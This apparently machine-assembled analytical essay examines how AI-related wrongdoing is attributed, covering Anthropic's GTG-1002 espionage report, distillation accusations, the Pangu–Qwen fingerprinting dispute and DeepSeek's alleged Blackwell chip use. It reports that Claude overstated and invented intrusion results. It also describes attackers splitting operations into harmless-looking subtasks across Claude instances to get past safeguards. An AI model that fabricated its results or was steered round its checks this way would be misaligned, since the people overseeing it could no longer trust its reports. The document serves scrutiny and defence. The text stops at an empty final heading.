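Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with authorities.

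People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The group's software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately, gave them to different instances of Claude and tracked the results.

Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts the group used or how Anthropic linked them. A link between the accounts is still plausible, because software that ran many attacks in the same way would have left a consistent pattern in the requests. But GTG-1002 is Anthropic's own label for a set of activity, and Anthropic hasn't connected it to a named organisation, such as an army unit, ministry or contractor.

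Anthropic's least supported claim is that a state sponsored the group. Its report calls the group "Chinese state-sponsored" without giving a reason or a level of confidence. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company made the attribution with "high confidence". Anthropic used the same words about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but those attributions were to companies, and it described the evidence for each.

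Some details in the report fit an intelligence service. The group was well resourced, had Claude sort stolen data by its intelligence value, and appears to have passed its access to other teams for longer operations. But criminals working for a government customer might do the same. Neither these details nor the group's tools, which were mostly common open-source programs, point to China more than to another country.

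Anthropic may well have had better evidence than it published. For example, it could have examined the language of the operators' instructions and when they gave them. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, a person spent between two and ten minutes reviewing Claude's findings and approving the attack. Because the operators had to sleep, even though Claude could work all night, the times of hundreds of such approvals might show a working day in a particular time zone. They could not show who was paying the operators. "Sponsored" is also a looser word than the legal test of instructions, direction or control.

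Anthropic later showed that it could explain a state-linked attribution without revealing much. In a September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) described a Russian espionage actor it calls GTG-20006. It said its attribution was consistent with public reporting that linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It also gave one operator's language and online handle, and compared his methods and targets with earlier activity. Readers can at least compare these claims with other investigators' findings, but Anthropic gave no similar details for GTG-1002.

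The account records may also misrepresent what happened to the victims, because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. A transcript could therefore describe a successful break-in that never took place. This makes the victims' own logs essential, as they were in the Hugging Face case, and may be why Anthropic distinguishes the 30 or so targets from the few intrusions it confirmed. Anthropic doesn't say whether it used victims' records to confirm them.

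### The critics' case and the withheld details

Security researchers objected within days. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish indicators that other defenders can look for on their own networks, but Anthropic published none. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Anthropic also did not name any of the open-source tools. A specialist who goes by djnn argued in the same article that such a report is mainly meant to tell others about a new kind of attack and the traces it leaves.

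Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said existing defences could already detect the methods Anthropic described. According to CyberScoop, he also complained that Anthropic had left little room for outsiders to validate its findings, although others thought the case confirmed existing fears about AI-assisted hacking. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

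Much of this criticism was about whether Claude had done most of the work, not whether the group was Chinese, but missing indicators make both claims harder to check. With a network address or a file hash, another security company might have recognised a group it was already following, perhaps under a different name and with different evidence about who employed it. Either indicator could also have shown that Anthropic had merged two groups by mistake.

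Anthropic has a commercial interest in how readers understand the case. In the same report, it argues that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defence, and it advises security teams to experiment with AI. It also has a stake in policy towards China, and says in the distillation post that it has consistently supported export controls and that the alleged campaigns strengthen the argument for them. These interests are a good reason to want an outside check, but they don't make the claims false. Anthropic also had a reason not to publish, since it was embarrassing to announce that spies had used its product to enter government agencies.

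Anthropic gives no reason in the GTG-1002 report for leaving so much out, though it said it had shared information privately with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. Providers generally withhold details because operators can learn what to change from published signals that exposed them, victims may want to stay anonymous, and police or intelligence agencies may still be using the evidence. These concerns could justify withholding victims' names and recent network addresses. They are a less convincing reason to withhold even a general account of why the company thought the group worked for China, especially since it later gave one for the Russian actor.

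### How China and the United States responded

A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded to the espionage accusation by saying that China does not support hacking, according to a New York Times report cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. His denial did not address any particular account or intrusion, but Anthropic had published few details that he could have answered.

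The accused developers said even less. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly by publication. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* cited DeepSeek's earlier statement that its V3 model used data collected from the web and that the company had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI. That statement did not address Anthropic's accusation, which concerned Claude. Alibaba had no comment on the June letter.

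Some of the dispute is about whether the conduct was wrong at all. Fortune (2026) notes disagreement over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but objects to competitors doing it through false accounts and against its terms of service. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the distillation debate has also allowed Washington to extend its domestic policy agenda into diplomacy. Even if this claim about American motives is right, Anthropic's description of the accounts could still be accurate.

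The US government publicly supported the distillation accusation in April. A White House memo of 23 April said the government "has information indicating" industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who signed the memo, made a slightly stronger claim on X. MeriTalk reports that he wrote that the United States "has evidence", but he did not describe it in the post.

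News coverage made the claim sound stronger. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) referred to "China-backed actors", which suggests government support, while the memo's phrase about entities based in China only gives their location. In his account of the Alibaba letter, Kundu reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese government of complicity, but he mentions no evidence for it, and complicity could mean anything from ordering the activity to knowingly ignoring it.

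In a cable on 24 April, the State Department instructed its diplomats around the world to warn foreign governments about models distilled from American ones. The cable also aimed to lay "the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach" (Satter, 2026). It mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February. The department sent a separate diplomatic message to be raised with Beijing, according to GDN Online's *State Department orders warning over AI IP theft*.

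Whether this corroborates Anthropic's accusations depends on where the government got its information. Intercepted messages between managers at one of the accused developers would be independent evidence, and might also show whether Chinese officials were involved. If the government was mostly repeating what American AI companies had told it, its statements would add political weight but no new evidence. OpenAI had made similar accusations, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now share information about suspected distillation. A second company's logs do provide a check on Anthropic's, although all three companies compete with the developers they accuse.

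Combining company data with state intelligence would be the most promising way to test claims of state direction. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues that existing US bodies lack the legal authority, classified systems and staff with security clearances to do this properly. She proposes a permanent centre where the government and AI companies would exchange such information, with an emphasis on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Anthropic took a smaller step in June 2026 by promising to show the government its threat reports before publishing them. Officials could then correct a mistaken attribution, but they could also press the company to drop an inconvenient one. Readers would need to know which findings the government had independently confirmed.

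Congress was considering penalties that would depend on these attributions. A House bill would create a public list of entities responsible for extracting the capabilities of American models and authorise sanctions against those entities. In June, two senators were planning a similar amendment to a defence bill. A company that denied the charge would have good reason to demand the metadata that Anthropic has kept private.

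### Why Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality

A US government order in June 2026 showed how little account records reveal about who is using an account. On 12 June, the government instructed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic turned both models off for every customer.

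The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut everyone out because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" and the order took effect at once. The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. General access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

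Network addresses and payment cards can suggest where a customer is, but they don't establish nationality. A French engineer living in Boston would probably have an American card, phone number and network address, while an American on holiday in Paris might appear to be French. The order applied to the engineer and not to the tourist, so blocking foreign addresses would have blocked the tourist and let the engineer through.

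This can be reconciled with Anthropic's claim four months earlier that it had traced accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. In February the company could concentrate on accounts that had already behaved suspiciously, search their history and publish only the cases it was sure of. In June it needed an immediate answer for every user, including the great majority who had done nothing unusual. The February evidence was also about users' employers rather than their citizenship, and a researcher at a Chinese company may be an American citizen.

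In response to the order, lawyers advised companies to prepare for similar demands. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) recommends that AI developers and their customers consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Passport checks would make a network of 20,000 false accounts much more expensive. But companies would have to hold sensitive documents on millions of ordinary users, and a reseller could still pay people to register with genuine passports and hand over the accounts.

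Passport checks would work least well for business customers. A company in Ohio that builds a chatbot on Claude may have thousands of users in many countries. Anthropic could verify the identity of the person who signed the contract and still not know who was typing the questions.

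## Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen: tracing one model to another

Investigators cannot use account records like Anthropic's to connect one model to another, so they have to examine the models themselves. They look for a measurable pattern in a model's weights or outputs, called a fingerprint, and use it to test the model's lineage, the chain of earlier models it derives from.

In July 2025 an anonymous group, HonestAGI, accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, based on a fingerprint test. Both companies are Chinese, and both had published their models' weights, so anyone in any country could repeat the test.

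### What HonestAGI measured

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. HonestAGI posted its analysis on GitHub four days later. Pangu Pro MoE is a "mixture of experts" with 72 billion weights, a model that contains many smaller networks and uses only some of them for each piece of text. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had made it by upcycling, which means building a larger model from the weights of a smaller one and continuing to train it. Upcycling is an ordinary technique, and Alibaba has used it on its own models, but HonestAGI accused Huawei of upcycling a rival's model and claiming to have trained its own from scratch.

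*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes HonestAGI's method. Each layer of a language model has four tables of weights, called query, key, value and output, that control how the model relates each word to the others. HonestAGI calculated the standard deviation of each table in every layer, which measures how widely the table's numbers are spread. Across the layers, these values form four curves per model, one for each type of table. HonestAGI rescaled the curves so that only their shapes mattered, then calculated the correlation between each Pangu curve and the matching Qwen curve. A correlation of 1 means that two curves have the same shape.

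The correlations averaged 0.927, with 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. HonestAGI also checked models with a known parent. The curves of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B nearly matched those of a version that Nvidia had fine-tuned (trained further for particular tasks). A model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller one also kept the shape of the smaller model's curves.

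zhangxinyue (2025) reports a second clue, a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code but weak evidence about the weights, because a company can use someone else's program to train a new model from random numbers.

HonestAGI later extended the comparison in an update preserved in sweetsky123's copy of the project, *LLM-Fingerprint*. Early Qwen models add numbers called biases to the query, key and value calculations, which most open models no longer do. Pangu has these biases too, and their curves show the same spike in the early layers as Qwen2.5-14B's.

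### Huawei's denial and the weak points in the analysis

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab acknowledged using open-source code, which it called "common practice", and said it had followed the licence terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei’s AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* mentions no explanation from Huawei for the correlation.

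HonestAGI's analysis gives no false-positive rate, the share of unrelated pairs of models that a test wrongly flags, and twelve models are too few to estimate one. They form only 66 pairs, and a test that wrongly flagged 4% of unrelated pairs would still have about a one in 15 chance of flagging none of the 66.

Each correlation is also calculated from only a few dozen layers, and neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other. Two curves that both rise smoothly towards the last layer will correlate strongly no matter who trained the models. Similar training methods could have the same effect, and Huawei might have copied some of Alibaba's settings along with its code. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. HonestAGI conceded in its update that some other models overlap in their value and output tables, the two where Pangu scored highest.

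The paper contains at least one careless error. In one place it says Pangu was trained on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and in another it says 15 trillion. It is also unclear who wrote the paper. It lists six names, but zhangxinyue describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. This matters less than it would for a witness, because others can repeat the calculation without trusting the authors.

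### The alleged insiders

An unsigned account in Chinese, apparently by someone who had worked on Pangu, alleged that a Huawei laboratory had continued training Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B and presented the result as a reworking of an older Pangu model with 135 billion weights. If true, this would make the accusation about Pangu Pro MoE more plausible, but it concerns a different pair of models.

HonestAGI said that several people claiming to belong to Huawei's team had sent messages confirming its findings, but admitted that it could not verify who they were. Other posts alleged that Pangu's developers had changed the model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read and write, and HonestAGI suggested that they did so to hide the copying. Pangu's vocabulary does differ from Qwen's, but a model trained independently would also have a different vocabulary.

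HonestAGI's original posting disappeared from GitHub, and the group said it did not know why. The dispute was still open in February 2026, when an updated version of *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) listed Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin".

Huawei may have the best evidence, because developers normally save copies of a model during training. If Huawei trained Pangu from scratch, its earliest copies should be close to random and show no relation to Qwen. Outsiders could test these copies if Huawei released them, but a foreign court would have difficulty forcing it to.

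### Comparing weights

Inherited weights are hard to disguise because further training leaves much of a model's internal arrangement unchanged. A model represents each token as a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The order of the numbers is arbitrary, since a developer could shuffle them in the same way for every token, adjust the rest of the model to match, and get identical behaviour. The random numbers at the start of training determine the order, and further training mostly preserves it because a different order would work no better.

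Zhang and Goldstein's test uses this fact in three steps. They take the lists for all the tokens that two models share and calculate the rotation that best lines up one model's lists with the other's. Then they find the reordering of positions closest to that rotation, and calculate a score, *c*, for how close it is. If the models are unrelated, the rotation is random and the score is low. For lists of length *n*, the probability of reaching a score of *c* by chance is roughly

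*p* ≈ *n*! × e^(−*c*²/2),

where *n*! is the number of possible reorderings.

The researchers tried the test on a model with a changed vocabulary, the kind of change alleged in the posts about Pangu. They deleted the token lists of a small Qwen model, gave it a different vocabulary and trained it further. The test showed no significant match after 1.6 billion tokens of training, but a very strong one after 3.3 billion. By 12 billion tokens the score was 325.9, with lists of length 896. Multiplying 896! (about 10²²⁵⁸) by the exponential term (about 10⁻²³⁰⁶³) gives a probability of a chance match of around 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁰.

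Such a number rules out a coincidence between unrelated starting weights, but it is not the probability that an accusation is wrong. A file could be mislabelled, for example, or two developers could have started from the same random numbers. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two random seeds (the settings that determine the starting numbers) on two datasets. Only models that shared a seed matched, and they did so even when they had learned from different data. *SeedPrints* likewise found traces of the seed that remained detectable throughout training. If two companies used the same software with the same default seed and model size, their models might therefore match even though neither had copied the other.

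The same experiment shows why comparing weights usually cannot detect distillation. A model trained on another model's answers, but starting from its own random weights, contains none of the other model's weights.

Published tests suggest that weight comparison is otherwise very accurate. *Independence Tests for Language Models* examined 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2 and detected all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2.

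Zhang and Goldstein also compared five methods, including HonestAGI's, on a benchmark called LeaFBench. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated model pairs, the methods detected very different shares of the related pairs.

| Method | Related pairs found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 37.4% |
| REEF | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 94.3% |
| HonestAGI's | 99.2% |
| Zhang and Goldstein's | 100% |

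This is the best published support for HonestAGI's method, and it comes from researchers with a competing method. But LeaFBench doesn't include models that developers enlarged from smaller ones, as Huawei allegedly did. The result also doesn't show whether 0.927 would have passed the 1% threshold.

A similarity score means little without such a threshold, and scores from different methods are not comparable. REEF compares the activity inside two models as they process the same 200 prompts. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduced a REEF score of only 0.816 for Qwen2.5-7B and Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that this kind of score also varies substantially with the number of prompts and the size of the models.

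### Comparing outputs

Many companies sell access to a model without publishing its weights, so investigators can only send it prompts and study its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that works this way. It sends the same random, unfinished pieces of text to the suspect model and its possible parent, and counts how often both choose the same next token. It avoids phrases such as "To be or not to", which nearly any model would complete the same way.

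Even unrelated models agree some of the time, so the test also needs control models known to be unrelated to the suspect. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 60% of prompts. That means little if it also agrees with one of the controls on 58%, but if no control exceeds 35%, chance is a poor explanation. Nikolić and colleagues call a model derived only if it agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control.

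The test was tried on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights, far smaller than Pangu. It found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct.

Shared knowledge of an obscure subject can be stronger evidence that one model was copied from another than agreement on common facts. Zhang and Goldstein recall a 2024 dispute in which people who suspected that Llama3-V was a copy of MiniCPM, a Chinese model, asked Llama3-V to read rare ancient inscriptions on oracle bones. Few developers would have had these inscriptions in their training data. On common subjects, *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) warns that unrelated models may give identical answers because they have learned the same public facts.

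Heavy fine-tuning can push a model's answers away from its parent's, and merging, which combines the weights of several models, can produce a model that slightly resembles each of them. With distillation, a student model trained on another's answers may agree with it closely without sharing any weights. Matching outputs therefore can't establish whether a model was built from another's weights or trained on its answers. Output tests also tend to assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. *Stemma* (2026), which needs detailed access to the original model but only text replies from the suspect, excludes providers that detect the test prompts or alter their answers.

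### Marks planted by the developer

A developer can also prepare for a dispute by planting a mark in its model before release. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) describes two main approaches. In one, the developer trains the model to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt, and later checks whether a suspect model gives the same reply. In the other, it trains a faint statistical pattern into the model's answers on a particular subject, then looks for the pattern across many of the suspect model's answers.

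Only the developer knows the secret, so Alibaba could have used a planted mark against Pangu but HonestAGI could not. The developer should deposit the secret with a third party before releasing the model, because otherwise it could search a rival's model for an odd reply and claim to have planted it. Revealing the secret to prove a claim may make it useless, because anyone who learns the prompt can block it.

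*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) notes that many marks can be weakened by fine-tuning, merging or compressing the model, or by changing the instructions it runs under. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports better results for a new mark based on meaning. The test detected the mark in all 57 trials (three models under 19 conditions each) and flagged none of the three unmarked originals. The 57 detections are encouraging, but three unmarked models are far too few to estimate a false-positive rate. Even a test that wrongly flagged half of all unmarked models would have a one-in-eight chance of flagging none of the three.

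Distillation weakens marks unless the copied answers include marked material. In the same paper's experiments on a small Qwen model, the new mark could pass to a student model if the student's training data overlapped with the marked subject. Five older marks failed in every distillation test.

| Method | Access needed | Common causes of missed matches | Common causes of false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
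| Comparing weights | Both models' weights | Distillation, some heavy modification | Shared random seed, poorly chosen threshold |
| Comparing outputs | Ability to question both models, plus controls | Heavy fine-tuning, merging, evasion | Similar training data, distillation mistaken for copying |
| Planted mark | The developer's secret and ability to question the suspect | Fine-tuning, merging, distillation | Ordinary replies that resemble the mark, a secret invented afterwards |

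### Why a match alone cannot carry an accusation

Suppose a developer uses a test with a 1% false-positive rate to check 1,000 models on Hugging Face, none of them related to its own. About 10 will match, and if the developer publicly accused whoever made them, it would be accusing innocent developers.

If the developer also tests one model that really is a copy, and the test detects it, the developer will have about 11 matches, one of them real, so any given match has only a 9% chance of being right. The developer then runs a second, independent test on those 11, also with a 1% false-positive rate. On average, only 0.1 of the 10 false matches will match again. If the second test also detects the real copy, a model that matches both times has about a 91% chance of being a copy.

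This improvement depends on the two tests failing for different reasons. If half of the false matches came from developers who used the same code and settings as the original, and that similarity also caused false matches on the second test, five would pass both. A double match would then be right only one time in six. HonestAGI argued that Pangu and Qwen matched in too many places to be a coincidence, but all of its comparisons used similar measurements on the same two models, and copied code or settings could have affected several of them. Comparing the token lists by Zhang and Goldstein's method, or looking for a mark that Alibaba had planted, would be a more independent check.

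Published results also depend on the base rate, the share of tested models that really are copies. At least 90% of the matches in Nikolić and colleagues' study were correct, but their benchmarks contained many derived models. A smaller share of the same test's matches would be correct in a search where copies were rare.

HonestAGI's search was small, which makes a false match less likely. Pangu appeared in 11 of its 66 pairs. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false match among those 11 would be about one in ten. The leftover copyright notice was a separate reason to look at Qwen. The evidence justified asking Huawei for its training records but did not establish that the company had copied the weights.

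### What a proven lineage would leave open

A match does not show which model came first. The correlation between Pangu and Qwen is the same in either direction, and only the release dates, 2024 for Qwen2.5 and 2025 for Pangu, suggest who could have copied whom. Two matching models may also both descend from a third. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method cannot yet determine the order of descent within a family of related models.

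Knowing a model's lineage also does little to identify who was running it when it caused harm, since thousands of people may have downloaded the same file. A developer that gives each business partner a copy with a different planted mark could find out whose copy leaked, but not who used it afterward. A victim might be unable to test for lineage at all, because network logs contain neither the model's weights nor its answers to chosen prompts.

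The original developer is not necessarily at fault either, since someone else may have removed the model's safeguards or trained it to attack computers. Alibaba would find it harder to defend itself if the version it released already behaved dangerously, so investigators would have to test that version for the same behaviour. If they found it, lineage tests could help them trace other models that had inherited the flaw and warn the people using them.

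## DeepSeek and restricted chips: locating a known training run

Comparing Pangu's weights with Qwen's could suggest that one model derived from the other, but it could not show which machines had trained either model or where those machines were. Governments that restrict chip sales want to know both. In February 2026, a US official claimed that DeepSeek, one of the Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of copying Claude's answers, had trained its next model on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from China. The official said the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The developer was already known, so the open questions were which chips it had used, where they were and how it had got access to them.

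### A claim without published evidence

On 23 February, Reuters reported a claim by an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration that DeepSeek had trained an AI model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite a US ban. The Straits Times also ran the article, as *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official said that DeepSeek had probably clustered the chips at its own data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the US government expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal them. The official would not say how the government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, and the article mentions no image, invoice or serial number.

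The official stated as fact that DeepSeek had used Blackwells, gave only a likely location for them, and did not say how DeepSeek got them. Two former White House officials were less careful. Saif Khan spoke of "smuggled Blackwells", and Chris McGuire, in The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, said that leading Chinese companies were "brazenly violating" US export controls. Both were reacting to the official's claim, and neither offered new evidence for it.

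The idea of smuggling came from earlier news reports. According to The Insider's *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель*, these reports said in December 2025 that smugglers had taken servers apart and brought Blackwells into China for DeepSeek. The reports may support the official's claim, but not if they and the official relied on the same informants.

DeepSeek and the US Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the "expansive use of export controls" without discussing the chips. A day later Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances.

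Few developers disclose what hardware they train on, so little can be inferred from DeepSeek's silence about its chips. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026), which examined the platform's 4,000 most downloaded models, notes that DeepSeek's documentation also doesn't mention the Huawei chips the company has reportedly used.

### What DeepSeek's published weights revealed

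DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April in two versions, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, and the official was presumably describing one or both. On 12 November, Unemployment Labs published technical evidence in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Unemployment Labs is a nonprofit research group led by Will DePue, who used to work at OpenAI.

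The random numbers that a model starts from leave traces after training, as the lineage researchers also found, and these traces can help identify the chip. A chip's processor cores share the work of generating the numbers, so where each number ends up depends on how many cores the chip has, even when the random seed is the same. DePue's group recovered the traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that would reproduce them.

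V4-Flash matched a layout for 148 cores, the number on Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. V4-Pro matched one for 152 cores, the number on the GB200 and GB300. All four chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, matched the older Hopper generation, which is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it used the H800, a Hopper chip.

A search this large will turn up some good matches by luck. The group calculated that the best chance match would score about 8 sigma, where one sigma is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. It classed six recent models from four Chinese companies as Blackwell models, and their strongest matches ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. A method that was wrong 10% of the time would still get all 24 right about once in 12 attempts, so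 that record is not decisive. But the group reproduced the V4-Flash match on physical Blackwell chips, and others can repeat the analysis because the weights are public. The only other explanation it found was specially configured AMD hardware, which it ruled out for V4-Flash and thought very unlikely for V4-Pro.

This is good evidence that somebody created V4's starting numbers on Blackwells. It is somewhat weaker evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on them, because a few rented chips could fill a model with random numbers. But developers have little reason to start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another, so the group's inference is reasonable.

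The weights contain nothing about location. Unemployment Labs says its findings do not establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the rules. The two versions of V4 also point to two kinds of Blackwell machine. Both could have been in Inner Mongolia, but DeepSeek could equally have used two sites or two suppliers. In *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, Mahadik (2026) points out that some Chinese companies use data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia may sell Blackwells. The November evidence therefore supports the official's claim about the chips but is not evidence for or against the claim about Inner Mongolia.

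### How large a training run has to be

Outsiders who want to find a training run from its physical traces have a much better chance with a large one. The size of a run is counted in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations, and the number of chips it needs follows from their speed and the time available:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed in use × seconds)

If a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses chips capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 40% of that speed, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. Finishing the run in that time takes about 32,000 chips. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the total is about 45 megawatts (MW), roughly the average consumption of 37,000 American homes.

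DeepSeek's runs have been much smaller. It disclosed using 2,048 chips for V3, which would draw about 3 MW, and reported that the final run took about 57 days. For V4, Unemployment Labs estimated the total FLOP from the model's size and the amount of training data, then divided by the speed of the chips. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the disclosed number.

| Training run | Chips | Length | Approximate power |
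|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, as DeepSeek reported it | 2,048 Hoppers | About 57 days | 3 MW |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Unemployment Labs' best estimate | 2,000–2,500 Blackwells | Two to three months | 4–5 MW, assuming 2 kW per chip |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 90 days | 45 MW |

The full range of the V4-Pro estimate is 750 to 6,000 chips, and according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), the researchers are not confident in their chip counts. Even 6,000 chips would draw only about 12 MW.

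A developer can also make a run less conspicuous by slowing it down. With 16,000 chips, the 10²⁶ run would take 180 days and draw about 22 MW. But these figures cover only a final training run. A company also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, so its data centre may be much bigger than its best-known run would require.

### Satellite images, heat and electricity

A commercial satellite can photograph a data centre in any country without the government's permission. The images can show new buildings, electrical substations, backup generators and the cooling units on or beside a building. Analysts can count the cooling units, look up the capacity of similar equipment and estimate the most heat the site could remove. Since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, that estimate gives a rough upper limit on the site's computing power.

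Cooling 45 MW of equipment entirely by evaporation would take about 1,600 tonnes of water a day, and cooling 3 MW would take about 100 tonnes. But Inner Mongolia is cold for much of the year, so a data centre there could often use outside air instead, leaving no unusual water consumption to find. Thermal satellite images can show warm buildings, but each pixel in some public images is about 100 metres across, so a small computing hall would blend into its surroundings.

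V3's 2,048 chips would fill 256 servers of eight chips each. These would fit in one hall of an ordinary data centre, alongside other companies' machines. Someone searching images of Inner Mongolia for a new building of the right size might miss DeepSeek's hall and find several unrelated buildings instead.

The local electricity company has more precise evidence, because its meters record how much power a site draws and when. A 3 MW increase would be obvious on the meter of a small site. But these companies are in China, and a foreign investigator can't order them to hand over their records. A power reading also doesn't identify the equipment, since a set of Blackwells and a larger set of older chips could draw the same 3 MW. Investigators would still have to find out separately what the cluster was used for.

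Images and power estimates alone therefore probably weren't enough to support the official's claim, which named a company, a region and a generation of chip. The government probably also had an informant, intercepted messages or records of the chips' journey. Publishing any satellite images it had would have let outsiders check that a suitable site existed, but not what was inside.

### Following the chips from the seller

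Before Nvidia's chips are used in a data centre, they pass through server makers and distributors, leaving a trail of invoices, customs declarations and lists of serial numbers. Most of these records are outside China, so US investigators can get many of them from American companies or friendly governments.

Suppose a Malaysian company bought 4,000 Blackwells and an inspector finds only 1,500 in its data centre. The serial numbers of the missing 2,500 can be traced to the seller but not to the present owner. To find the owner, investigators need a shipping record, a witness or a chip that turns up somewhere. Taking servers apart, as the smugglers allegedly did for DeepSeek, makes the chips harder to trace because the parts no longer match the description on the original invoice.

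Most public evidence of this kind is still only suspicion. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre operator suspected of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department has faced criticism for not putting the company on the US trade blacklist. The Vanguard also mentions a report of Nvidia B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, a Chinese state-owned company. That would be evidence of a Chinese user, but a network address does not show which building a chip is in, and nothing in the report connects these chips to DeepSeek.

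Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose both their chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures could show whether a site is running the chips it imported. A site with 10,000 imported chips should draw about 14 MW when busy, at 1.4 kW per chip. If it never drew more than 4 MW, most of the chips might be in storage, awaiting installation or resold, and an inspector could visit to count them.

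### Timing a chip's reply

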